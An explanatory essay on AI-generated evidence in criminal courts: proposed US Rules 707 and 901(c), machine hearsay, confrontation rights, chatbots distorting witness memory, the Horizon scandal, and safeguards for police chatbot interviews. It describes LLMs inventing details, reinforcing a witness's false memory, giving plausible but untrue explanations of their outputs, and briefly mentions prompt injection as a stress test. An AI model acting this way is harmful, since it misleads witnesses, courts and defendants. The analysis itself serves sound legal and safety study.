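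Rule 707 would be narrower than its title, which refers to evidence "produced by artificial intelligence". It would not apply to a statement that an LLM drafts from the victim's interview, because that statement is not an expert opinion. It also would not apply to the victim's memory after a conversation with a chatbot. It could apply to some phone evidence but not all. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but that an AI tool's conclusions about who was working with whom should face a stricter test.

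### Whether courts need the rule

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted more than 70 written comments on the rule. Of the 59 that arrived by the February deadline, three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

The American Bar Association called Rule 707 redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Those rules do cover it when an expert testifies, but they do not help when the witness is an officer who only operated the tool. The US Justice Department instead told the committee that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and that judges could already demand an expert under their general power to control a trial.

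Owens replied that federal defenders were already seeing such evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also thought the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. The two accounts can both be true. Most federal defendants plead guilty, so a defence lawyer can find an AI-generated conclusion in the prosecution's file that no judge ever rules on.

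In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that favours free markets and limited government, pointed out that Rule 707's term "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes a computer printout. It also argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence, because a party that could not find a credible expert might see it as an invitation to offer the software's answer alone.

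Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised the committee, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She had suggested limiting the rule to "computer-generated conclusions", which would exclude printouts and emails. Her answer is persuasive because adding a reliability test cannot make it easier to offer evidence that currently faces no such test. The revised draft also weakens the Foundation's objection because it normally requires an expert.

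Supporters disagreed about how strict the rule should be. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it, arguing that AI output often works like expert testimony (*Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*). Some commenters wanted to require an expert in every case. At a January hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a witness argued that Rule 702 uses the vocabulary of human experts and that algorithms need their own standards. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, saw a practical difficulty with separate standards, because a judge would have to apply one test to an expert and another to the AI system the expert relied on.

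### Deepfakes and the delay to both rules

The committee is also working on a draft Rule 901(c) for deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. If the defendant claims that someone fabricated the footage of him on the bicycle, he would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was fake. A bare accusation would fail. Prosecutors would then have to persuade the judge that the footage was more likely than not genuine. At present, testimony from a friend who recognises him could be enough to get the video to the jury, even though a deepfake could fool the friend too.

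Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could make the initial showing if a fake is undetectable. Capra suggested looking at where the file came from, such as which device it was on. Furman worried instead that a defendant might meet the requirement with only a sworn denial. In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of 931 respondents had dealt with a deepfake challenge, but one described a defendant who had fabricated a recording that led to another person's indictment.

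On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance either rule. Members agreed to discuss both with technologists and trial lawyers at a mini-conference in the autumn. The Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting committees, met on 3 and 4 June but had no proposal to approve or reject, because Furman's report presented the AI rules for information only.

The mini-conference was scheduled for 15 October to decide whether the rules were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The next day, International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had both warned about deepfakes in US courts. The warnings did not produce quick agreement, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking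 Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported in May that even a revived Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. Until then, judges will decide case by case. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* reports that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, does not plan to issue standing orders on AI. Waiting lets the committee learn from real disputes, but it does not help a defendant whose lawyer does not know to ask about the software.

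### Can a machine be a declarant?

American hearsay rules cover only statements by people, because Federal Rule 801 defines a declarant as the person who made the statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally re-entering the United States said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors used a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates that an agent had recorded. A federal appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically. A marker that a person had placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay.

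New York's highest court reached a similar result in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), which concerned software that calculates how strongly a DNA mixture points to a suspect. The defendant wanted to examine the source code and argued that he had a right to confront it as a witness. The court held that source code is not a declarant. The software's developer had testified, so the defence could question at least one person.

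These rulings fit the wording of the rules, but they leave a defendant with few ways to challenge a machine's conclusion. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Roth explains that a program can mislead a court through a coding error, a designer's false assumption or ambiguous output, much as a witness can by lying, misremembering or speaking ambiguously. Cross-examination cannot expose the program's faults, so Roth recommends other methods, such as letting the defence test the machine before trial and see its earlier outputs on the same question.

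Access of this kind would probably be more useful than source code when the machine is an LLM. If a drafting tool produced a victim's statement that mentioned a knife, the defence could run the same model on the same transcript 50 times. If the knife appeared in only six of those drafts, the jury would have good reason to think the model had invented it. The test works only if the police kept the transcript, the instructions and the exact version of the model.

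### Whom does the defence cross-examine?

The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant in the United States the right to confront the witnesses against him. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally cannot use an absent witness's "testimonial" statement unless she is unavailable to testify and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine her. Broadly, a statement is testimonial if its main purpose is to establish facts for a prosecution. A robbery victim's signed police statement would qualify, while her call for help during the robbery usually would not. Her answers to a police chatbot an hour later would probably be testimonial, but a message asking a general chatbot how to calm down would not.

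If a witness signs a statement drafted by an LLM, the defence would cross-examine her about it. This is fair as long as she knows what the statement says. Suppose the model added that the robber held a knife, and she signed without noticing. By signing, she arguably adopted that sentence as her own, but in court she may say only that she does not remember telling anyone about a knife. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), a prison officer with a severe head injury had identified his attacker from hospital but could no longer remember seeing him. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the defendant's right to confront the officer was satisfied because the officer took the stand and answered questions. The same reasoning would allow the prosecution to use the sentence about the knife, even though software added it and no person could explain why.

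If she never signed the draft, the sentence about the knife is not hearsay, because no person made the statement. But prosecutors could not honestly authenticate the draft as a record of what she said. The officer who ran the tool could explain what he typed and checked. An engineer from the vendor could say how often such tools add details, but could not explain why this one added a knife.

Prosecutors also cannot avoid confrontation by having another witness repeat an absent person's work. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who tested drugs that police had found with Jason Smith had left the laboratory by the time of his trial. Another analyst, who had not tested the drugs, read her notes and gave what he called an independent opinion. Arizona's courts reasoned that the notes only explained the basis of his opinion. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the notes supported his opinion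 only if they were true. It sent the case back for Arizona's courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

Suppose the robbery victim does not come to court, and an officer who never met her reads out an AI summary of her police interview. The summary helps prosecutors only if what she told the police was true, so the defendant needs to cross-examine her. Under the logic of *Smith*, prosecutors should not be able to avoid this by arguing that the summary is a machine's output and a machine is not a declarant. The result is less certain if an expert relies on the summary without repeating it to the jury. Furman reports that lower courts are split on whether *Smith* forbids such reliance, although most appear to think it does.

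Translation software creates a similar problem. In *United States v. Charles* (2013), a federal appeals court held that an interpreter had made the English statements attributed to a Creole-speaking defendant, so the defendant had a right to question the interpreter. Other federal courts often treat an interpreter as a conduit for the speaker's words. If software did the translating, there would be no interpreter to question under either approach, so the original recording would matter more.

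An expert who uses an LLM can at least take responsibility for the result. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports on an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help write his report. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal judge in Minnesota excluded a declaration by an expert on misinformation after GPT-4o had added citations to nonexistent articles. Lawyers found that error by looking up the articles, but they could not do the same for an invented detail in a victim's statement about something only she and the robber saw.

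Sometimes the person shown speaking in an AI-generated video cannot be questioned. In 2025 an Arizona judge watched an AI-generated video of Christopher Pelkey, who had died in a road-rage shooting, before sentencing the man who killed him. Pelkey's sister had written the words his likeness spoke. Confrontation rights apply much less strictly at sentencing than at trial, but the video still presented a living person's words as those of a dead man. International Business Times UK has since reported that an Arizona court overturned the sentence in a case involving an AI-generated victim video.

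### A knife that a chatbot may have suggested

Live testimony avoids most hearsay problems, but it does not correct a distorted memory. Suppose the robbery victim tells the emergency call handler that a man pushed her over and took her bag. She mentions no weapon, and the handler does not ask about one. An hour later she types to a police chatbot that he may have had something in his hand. The chatbot replies that this fits other reports of a man with a knife. The next day she tells an officer that the man had a kitchen knife with a black handle, and says she is certain. Police find her bag in the defendant's flat, but no knife.

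The chatbot's reply could make reports of a knife much less reliable. Suppose that 30 in 100 such robberies involve a knife and that every victim who sees one reports it. For the other 70, assume the false-memory rates from the experiment by Chan and colleagues, about 11% without an interviewer and 36% with the reinforcing chatbot. Without the chatbot, about eight victims would report a knife that was not there, so 79% of knife reports would be true. With it, about 25 would, and only 55% of the reports would be true. Real victims may be harder to mislead than volunteers. The jury would hear equally sincere testimony with or without the chatbot.

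US federal law has no rule specific to this problem. Rule 602 requires a witness to have personal knowledge, but she was there, so a judge would probably find that she meets this low standard. Under Rule 403, the judge could exclude her evidence about the knife as too likely to mislead the jury. The defence could also argue, by analogy with lineups, that police suggestion violated due process. That argument would be much weaker if she had used a private chatbot, because the Supreme Court has limited the lineup rule to suggestion that police arranged. The three approaches that courts took to hypnosis and child interviews address the problem more fully.

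A court could let the witness describe the knife and rely on cross-examination to test her memory. The best argument for this is that the jury could read her hesitant message, the chatbot's reply and her later certainty in order in the log, which is far more than the jury had in most of the hypnosis cases. It could then reject the knife and still believe that the defendant robbed her. The best argument against it is that she believes what she is saying. A lawyer can show that the chatbot mentioned a knife first, but she will answer honestly that she can see the black handle in her mind. There will also be no cross-examination if the defendant pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence for armed robbery.

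A stricter court could exclude everything she first recalled after the chat, as California does with hypnosis. She could then testify only to what she reported in the emergency call, so she could describe the push and the theft but not the knife. One argument for exclusion is that neither she nor an expert can tell whether she saw the black handle or imagined it. Exclusion would also give police a strong reason to stop using chatbots that comment on answers. But an emergency call is a very incomplete record of what a person remembers. If she had seen the knife clearly but was too frightened to mention it, the rule would exclude a true memory. Chatbots are also much more common than hypnotists, and a broad ban could punish a victim for asking one for help when distressed.

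The third possibility is a taint hearing, as in *Michaels*. The defence would produce the log, and the prosecution would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that her memory of the knife was reliable anyway. A second witness who saw a blade, or a cut on the strap of her bag, might be enough. A hearing would let the court consider the knife separately from the rest of her account. But it has the same weakness that New Jersey found in its hypnosis conditions, because the log cannot record what she imagined by herself afterwards.

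The hearing seems the best choice in this case because the police ran the chatbot, the log exists, and only one important detail is in doubt. The court would probably exclude her testimony about the knife but admit the rest of her account of the robbery. If she had used a private chatbot and deleted the conversation, neither side could prove much at a hearing, and cross-examination might be the only realistic option. A defendant who had discussed her own case with a chatbot would need different treatment, because *Rock v. Arkansas* protects her right to testify.

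In *R v FGD*, the leading ruling on AI and a witness's testimony, the Court of Appeal took the first approach by sending the evidence to a new jury. But that case concerned coaching after a recorded interview. No comparably well-known ruling deals with a witness whom a chatbot questioned before the police did.

### Fairness and the computer presumption in England and Wales

In the Crown Court, the defence would ask the judge to exclude the evidence about the knife as unfair under section 78 of PACE. The judge can exclude it even if the police acted in good faith, but a breach of their codes does not automatically require exclusion. This flexibility lets a judge exclude one detail without a special hearing, but it also makes the result hard to predict, because section 78 lists no conditions and places no fixed burden on the prosecution to prove that a memory is reliable. The section covers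 only prosecution evidence, so it would not apply to an alibi witness whom a chatbot had coached.

An English case involving hypnosis shows why the defence needs the record of the questioning. In 1994 the Court of Appeal quashed Eddie Browning's conviction for murdering a stranded motorist because the defence had never received a video of a witness describing a car under hypnosis. A log of the robbery victim's chat could be just as important, and a lawyer who does not know about the chat can make little use of section 78.

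Until 2000, section 69 of PACE required a party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this burdensome and often pointless, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then applied a common-law presumption that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

The Horizon scandal showed the danger of presuming that a computer works properly. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, reported shortfalls at branches where no money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices were convicted based on its figures. One of them, Seema Misra, went to prison while pregnant in 2010, although her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon's faults. Under the presumption, defendants had to point to a fault, but the Post Office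 and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records that would have revealed it. The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon had contained serious bugs, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

The presumption was only partly to blame. The Post Office also failed to disclose what it knew, and a stronger rule on proof would have done little if its witnesses had kept vouching for the system. But a rule requiring the Post Office to prove that Horizon was reliable would at least have made reliability an issue from the start of each case.

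In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It distinguished software-generated evidence from ordinary digital material such as text messages. The distinction is useful because making prosecutors prove that every phone worked would bring back the problem that led to the repeal of section 69. The consultation did not change the law.

The presumption suits LLMs especially badly. Horizon produced false figures because it malfunctioned, but an LLM can make up a detail such as a knife while working as designed. Evidence that the system was running normally would therefore be almost no help in judging whether a particular sentence was true. Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 helps a little. If a machine's statement depends on information from a person, the party offering the statement must prove that the information was accurate. That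 covers a wrong address typed by an officer, but not a detail that the model added on its own.

### Canada's approach

Canadian federal law requires slightly more than English law from a party offering an electronic record. In England, the defendant has to find a fault before that party has to say anything about the computer. Under the Canada Evidence Act, the party can establish the integrity of the system with evidence that the computer was working properly, or that any fault did not affect the record, and the other side can rebut this. But a statement that an LLM was "working properly" would be no more informative in Canada than in England.

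The Canadian Judicial Council also revised its guidance in October to help federally appointed judges deal with AI tools and deepfakes, according to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026). Such guidance can help judges decide what to ask, but it cannot change the burden of proof. Ontario has gone further by drafting rules of court on AI evidence.

The closest Canadian authority on a witness influenced by a chatbot is again a hypnosis case. In *R v Trochym* (2007), a neighbour first told Toronto police that she had seen Stephen Trochym leaving a murdered woman's flat on a Thursday. After hypnosis, she said it was a Wednesday, which fitted the prosecution's case. The Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial and held that memories recovered through hypnosis are presumptively inadmissible, because nobody had shown the technique to be reliable enough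 for court. It left room for a witness to testify about matters not covered under hypnosis. If a Canadian judge treated the chatbot the same way, the robbery victim could still describe the push and the theft of her bag, provided she had discussed only the knife with the chatbot.

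## Which existing safeguards carry over to a chatbot interviewer?

A judge has a chance of telling a witness's own memory from a chatbot's suggestion only if the police kept the two apart from the start. The older rules for interviews and lineups show how to do that, and most of them have a workable version for software. Researchers have tested some of these versions with chatbots, but the case for others rests on research with human interviewers:

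| Safeguard for human interviewers | Version for a chatbot | Evidence for the chatbot version |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the interview | A complete interaction log | Inferred from research on recorded interrogations |
| Blind administration | A model that never receives the police theory or suspect details | Inferred from research on lineups |
| Open questions | A tested limit on what the model may ask | Partly tested: better instructions produced many more open questions, but not every time |
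| No confirming feedback | No praise and no elaboration | Tested in one experiment: people accepted fewer false details from a chatbot that did not comment on answers |
| Immediate confidence statement | A free account, saved before any follow-up question | Partly tested: an early account improved later recall, but its value to a court is inferred |

### What the log should contain

An interaction log is the complete record of an AI session. For a witness interview, it should include:

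- the instructions that the police or the vendor gave the model, and any case material it could read
- the model's name, exact version and settings, including how random its word choice was
- every question and answer in the original language, with times
- anything else on the witness's screen, such as pictures or suggested answers
- any question that a filter blocked or an officer rewrote
- every draft statement, with each edit and the name of the person who made it

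If the witness spoke her answers, the police also need the audio.

A transcript contains only the questions and answers, so it would not show why a chatbot asked a robbery victim about a red jacket. An officer may have mentioned the jacket in the instructions, or the model may have found it in the case file or made it up. A court would want to know which, because a hint from an officer raises a question about police conduct, while a design fault could affect hundreds of other cases. Calder and colleagues warn that if the police cannot produce the prompts, a court may ask whose version of events the statement gives. They add that a vendor may withdraw a model version or go out of business. A police force should therefore require its vendor to keep each version available until the trials and appeals that depend on it are over.

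Even a full log does not show whether someone beside the victim is telling her what to write. A camera would, but it would also deter people who chose to type so that no one would see or hear them. The chatbot can at least ask whether anyone is with her, and whether she has already discussed the events with another person or AI system.

### What the model should not know

An officer who does not know which photograph shows the suspect cannot hint at it, and this safeguard carries over to a chatbot because a model cannot reveal a detail it never received. The police would give the chatbot no names, descriptions, footage or statements from other witnesses. They would switch off internet search, since the model could otherwise find news reports of the crime. Each witness would start a new session, because some chatbots carry information from one conversation into the next. The model also should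 not be given the list of points to prove, which would indicate what answers the prosecution needs.

Withholding the case file is easier with software than with people, since an officer cannot forget a briefing. It prevents the model from leaking details from the file, but the model may still invent details. For example, it may ask about a car simply because robbers in its training text often drive away in one.

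Before a lineup, the officer tells the witness that the culprit may not be in it. A chatbot could similarly tell a witness that it does not know what happened and that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.

### What it may ask and how it may reply

A fixed script, like ChatCharlie's, is the easiest limit to check. Templates that repeat the witness's own words allow some follow-up, and an LLM could choose among approved questions without writing any. If the police want the LLM to write questions, a separate program could check each one before the witness sees it and block any that offers a choice of answers or names an object she has not mentioned. That program will also make mistakes, especially if it is another LLM. Calder and colleagues note that LLMs that evaluate other LLMs have their own biases.

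After each answer, the chatbot could reply "Thank you, I have saved that," which doesn't hint at whether the answer was right. The chatbot should not summarise the answer in its own words, because a summary can present a guess as a fact. It can still use kind words, but the police should probably write them in advance, because making a model sound warmer can also make it more likely to agree with the person it is interviewing.

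### The account to save first

At a lineup, the officer records how sure the witness is before anyone comments on her choice. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot interview is to save the witness's account in her own words, including any doubts, before asking follow-up questions. She can correct the account later, but the original stays in the log. If the police then hold a lineup, they still need to record her confidence in her choice separately.

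The saved account also limits the damage from an improper later question, because a court could keep the account and exclude only what came after that question. Jurors would need to know that she wrote the account before anyone had asked about particular details. The account would not help if another chatbot had already influenced her.

### One witness and two chatbots: an invented example

These two exchanges are invented. An hour after a robbery, the victim opens a police chatbot and types, "A man pushed me over from behind and took my bag. I think he got away on a bike." Police have footage of a man in a red jacket cycling down the next street, but they do not know whether he is the robber.

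The first chatbot is badly designed. The police have given it the case file and told it to be supportive and to help produce a strong statement. It replies, "You're doing brilliantly, and the bike fits what we have on camera. Was his jacket red?" She types that it might have been. "That matches," it answers, and drafts a statement for her to sign: "I saw the man cycle away. He was wearing a red jacket."

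The jacket in this draft came from the footage, so the witness's description adds nothing to it, but a prosecutor who reads the draft will see a description that fits the footage. The draft also leaves out her doubt and describes her seeing a bicycle, when she only thought he had used one. By the trial, she may remember seeing both the jacket and the bicycle.

The second chatbot has been told only that she is reporting a crime. It tells her that it is an AI system, that it does not know what happened and that she should not guess. It asks her to write down everything she remembers and saves her answer. Then it writes, "You said you think he got away on a bike. Tell me more about that." She explains that she heard a clicking sound, like someone freewheeling, but did not look up. When it asks what she remembers about his clothes, she types, "Dark, I think. A hood." The chatbot thanks her and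 saves that answer too.

This account is less convenient for the police but much more useful. The clicking is independent evidence of a bicycle, because she described it without knowing about the footage. The dark clothes she described don't match the man in red. He may be innocent, or she may have misjudged the colour under the street lights. An officer now has a reason to look for other cyclists on the footage, which the badly designed chatbot would not have provided.

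### How a flawed chatbot differs from a careless officer

One badly worded instruction can affect every interview a chatbot conducts, whereas a careless officer affects only their own. This matters most when a case has several witnesses.

Suppose that 10,000 robberies each have two witnesses and that none of the robbers used a car. Different officers question the two witnesses, and one officer in ten asks, "Which way did the car go?" A quarter of the witnesses who hear this question come to report a car. Now suppose instead that ten police forces handle 1,000 of these robberies each, that each force uses its own chatbot to question witnesses, and that one of the ten chatbots always asks about the car.

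| | Witnesses who hear the question | Witnesses who falsely report a car | Robberies in which both witnesses do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 2,000 | 500 | About 6 |
| Chatbots | 2,000 | 500 | About 63 |

The number of mistaken witnesses is the same, but they agree with each other ten times as often. Courts value agreement between witnesses because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, and a shared interviewer weakens that reasoning. But once somebody notices the bad question, the police can search the logs for every case it affected. They could not do that for an officer's bad habit if nobody had recorded the interviews.

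A vendor can also change a chatbot overnight by updating the model. Earlier test results then no longer apply to the system questioning witnesses, so the police need to stay on one version and test any new one before switching to it. Even a single version will vary from one interview to the next, as GPT-4 did with the excerpts from child interviews.

A lawyer cannot cross-examine the model either. If asked why it mentioned the jacket, an LLM will produce a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with how it generated the question. An officer's explanation can also be wrong, since people often do not notice the hints they give. But a jury can watch the officer answer, and the officer can lose her job for lying.

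Rerunning the model partly makes up for this, as it does with a drafted statement. An expert could restart the interview just before the question about the jacket and run that step 100 times. If the model asks about a red jacket in 90 of the runs, the cause is probably in its instructions or the case file. The method works for only one question at a time, because nobody knows how the real witness would have answered a different question.

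### Testing before the first real witness

The police can also test a chatbot interviewer thousands of times before it meets a witness, using simulated witnesses to count how often it breaks its limits. If it asks no leading questions in 300 test interviews, the true rate of interviews with a leading question could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a service that conducts 50,000 interviews a year, that would mean up to 500 with a leading question. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the police would need about 3,000 test interviews without a leading question, which is affordable with simulated witnesses.

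Tests with simulated witnesses measure only the chatbot's behaviour, because a simulated witness has no memory to distort. To measure the chatbot's effect on memory, researchers would have to stage an event, randomly assign people who saw it to be questioned by the chatbot or a trained officer, and question them again months later. The participants should include people with learning disabilities and people who begin with a mistaken belief about the event. Testers should also try to break the system, for example with the prompt injection that Calder and colleagues describe, in which a user types text that overrides the developer's instructions.

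There is no agreed standard for passing such tests. Calder and colleagues cite a review of 445 LLM benchmarks that found many were not valid measurements. Milne and May (2026), in *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?*, are preparing a list of the errors LLMs could make in police work. They separate false statements, content that does not match the source material, and failures at the task itself. The last category matters in interviews because a leading question can do harm even if everything in it is true.

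Few police forces could do this testing alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* counts more than 18,000 American law enforcement agencies, about three quarters of which have fewer than 25 officers. The memo proposes that the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm, develop test methods and assess every product, much as another federal agency already tests facial recognition software. The proposal concerns police reports, but some report-writing products already interview the officer aloud and write up the answers. Those officers may later testify, so they need the same protection from leading questions as other witnesses.

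### What guidance and law require so far

Police guidance on AI in England and Wales is mostly general. The College of Policing's *New technology guidance and APPs published* (2025) introduced advice on how to select, test and embed AI, to be read with a checklist and the National Police Chiefs' Council's AI covenant, playbook and strategy. The covenant commits forces to principles such as transparency and accountability. The College's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) sets a more concrete rule that staff must not use Copilot to create, review or edit evidential material without specific approval. That should stop an officer from using Copilot to improvise a witness interview, but the value of any approval depends on how well the tool has been tested.

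Police.AI could do that testing. It has about 50 employees and £75 million over three years, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice*. For the interview itself, *Achieving Best Evidence*, the official guidance on interviewing victims and witnesses, is the better starting point. Milne and May contrast the decades of research behind such methods with police forces' rapid adoption of AI without acceptable scientific standards.

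JUSTICE (2025), a British law reform charity, proposes a broader framework with two requirements. An AI project should improve access to justice, the fairness of decisions or openness to scrutiny, and everyone involved should have to pause, redesign or stop it if they find a significant risk to human rights or the rule of law. A chatbot that reached victims who would never call the police could meet the first requirement, while one that only saved officers' time might not. The duty to stop is valuable, but a force needs to decide in advance how many leading questions are too many. Otherwise, it could dismiss each failure as tolerable.

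American groups disagree about whether testing is enough. Stanley (2024), in *AI Generated Police Reports Raise Concerns Around Transparency, Bias*, reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposes AI drafts of police reports altogether. The Federation of American Scientists would let police departments use the tools if research shows where they are safe and effective. The ACLU's concern that AI text could change an officer's memory applies at least as much to a witness.

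The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it does not govern police in the United States or in England and Wales. Since August 2026, it has required companies that provide AI systems for direct conversation to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission (2026) explains that the law exempts some investigative tools, such as AI undercover agents, but not public chatbots for reporting crime or virtual assistants that collect witness statements. A notice buried in the terms and conditions is not enough. The duty does not apply when an officer talks to the witness and uses AI suggestions. Telling people about the AI is honest, but it will not protect their memories; participants in the robbery experiment knew that they were talking to a chatbot.

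The Act's heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems and include risk management, automatic logs and human oversight. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation from the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the law enforcement uses on the Act's list. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless a significant design change triggers the duties sooner.

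A chatbot that only takes a witness's account may not be on that list. In draft examples, the European Commission treats software as high-risk if it assesses a witness's credibility or uses victims' statements to predict domestic violence. It does not treat police chatbots that give general information as high-risk, and it gives no example of a chatbot that interviews witnesses. The Act may therefore regulate software that scores testimony more strictly than a chatbot that can change what a witness says. Its logging rule is also weaker than a court would need. Police must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but a criminal case can easily take longer, and the rule does not expressly require a copy of the whole conversation.

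### Cost, delay and lost evidence

Text logs are cheap to store, but each one adds to the disclosure work that drafting tools already create. JUSTICE accepts that reducing the risks of AI may take longer and cost more. Police could reduce the disclosure work by publishing the chatbot's standard instructions once and citing the version number in each case. Lawyers would then need to read only the interview and anything unusual about it.

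Delay is also harmful because witnesses forget. A victim who waits a week for an officer while the police test a chatbot may lose details that an early account would have preserved. This is a good reason to start with a simple scripted chatbot, which needs much less testing than an LLM that writes its own questions, but it does little to justify using an untested LLM.

Blocking a chatbot's bad questions is more useful than having an officer review the log later. In an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, which the Federation of American Scientists describes, experienced officers who corrected reports containing planted errors missed many of them, including a false claim that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text and were not working on real cases, so trained officers might do better. But even a perfect reviewer who reads the log the next morning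 would find a leading question only after the witness had heard it, so police should practise spotting bad questions in mock interviews.

The most serious objection is that strict limits will lose true evidence. Some witnesses mention an important detail only when asked about it directly. A chatbot given no information about the case cannot ask whether the robber wore a red jacket, even if the answer would clear an innocent man. An officer can ask about the robber's clothing in a recorded interview after the chatbot has saved the witness's free account. If a witness will speak only to the chatbot, the police may have to accept a shorter account.
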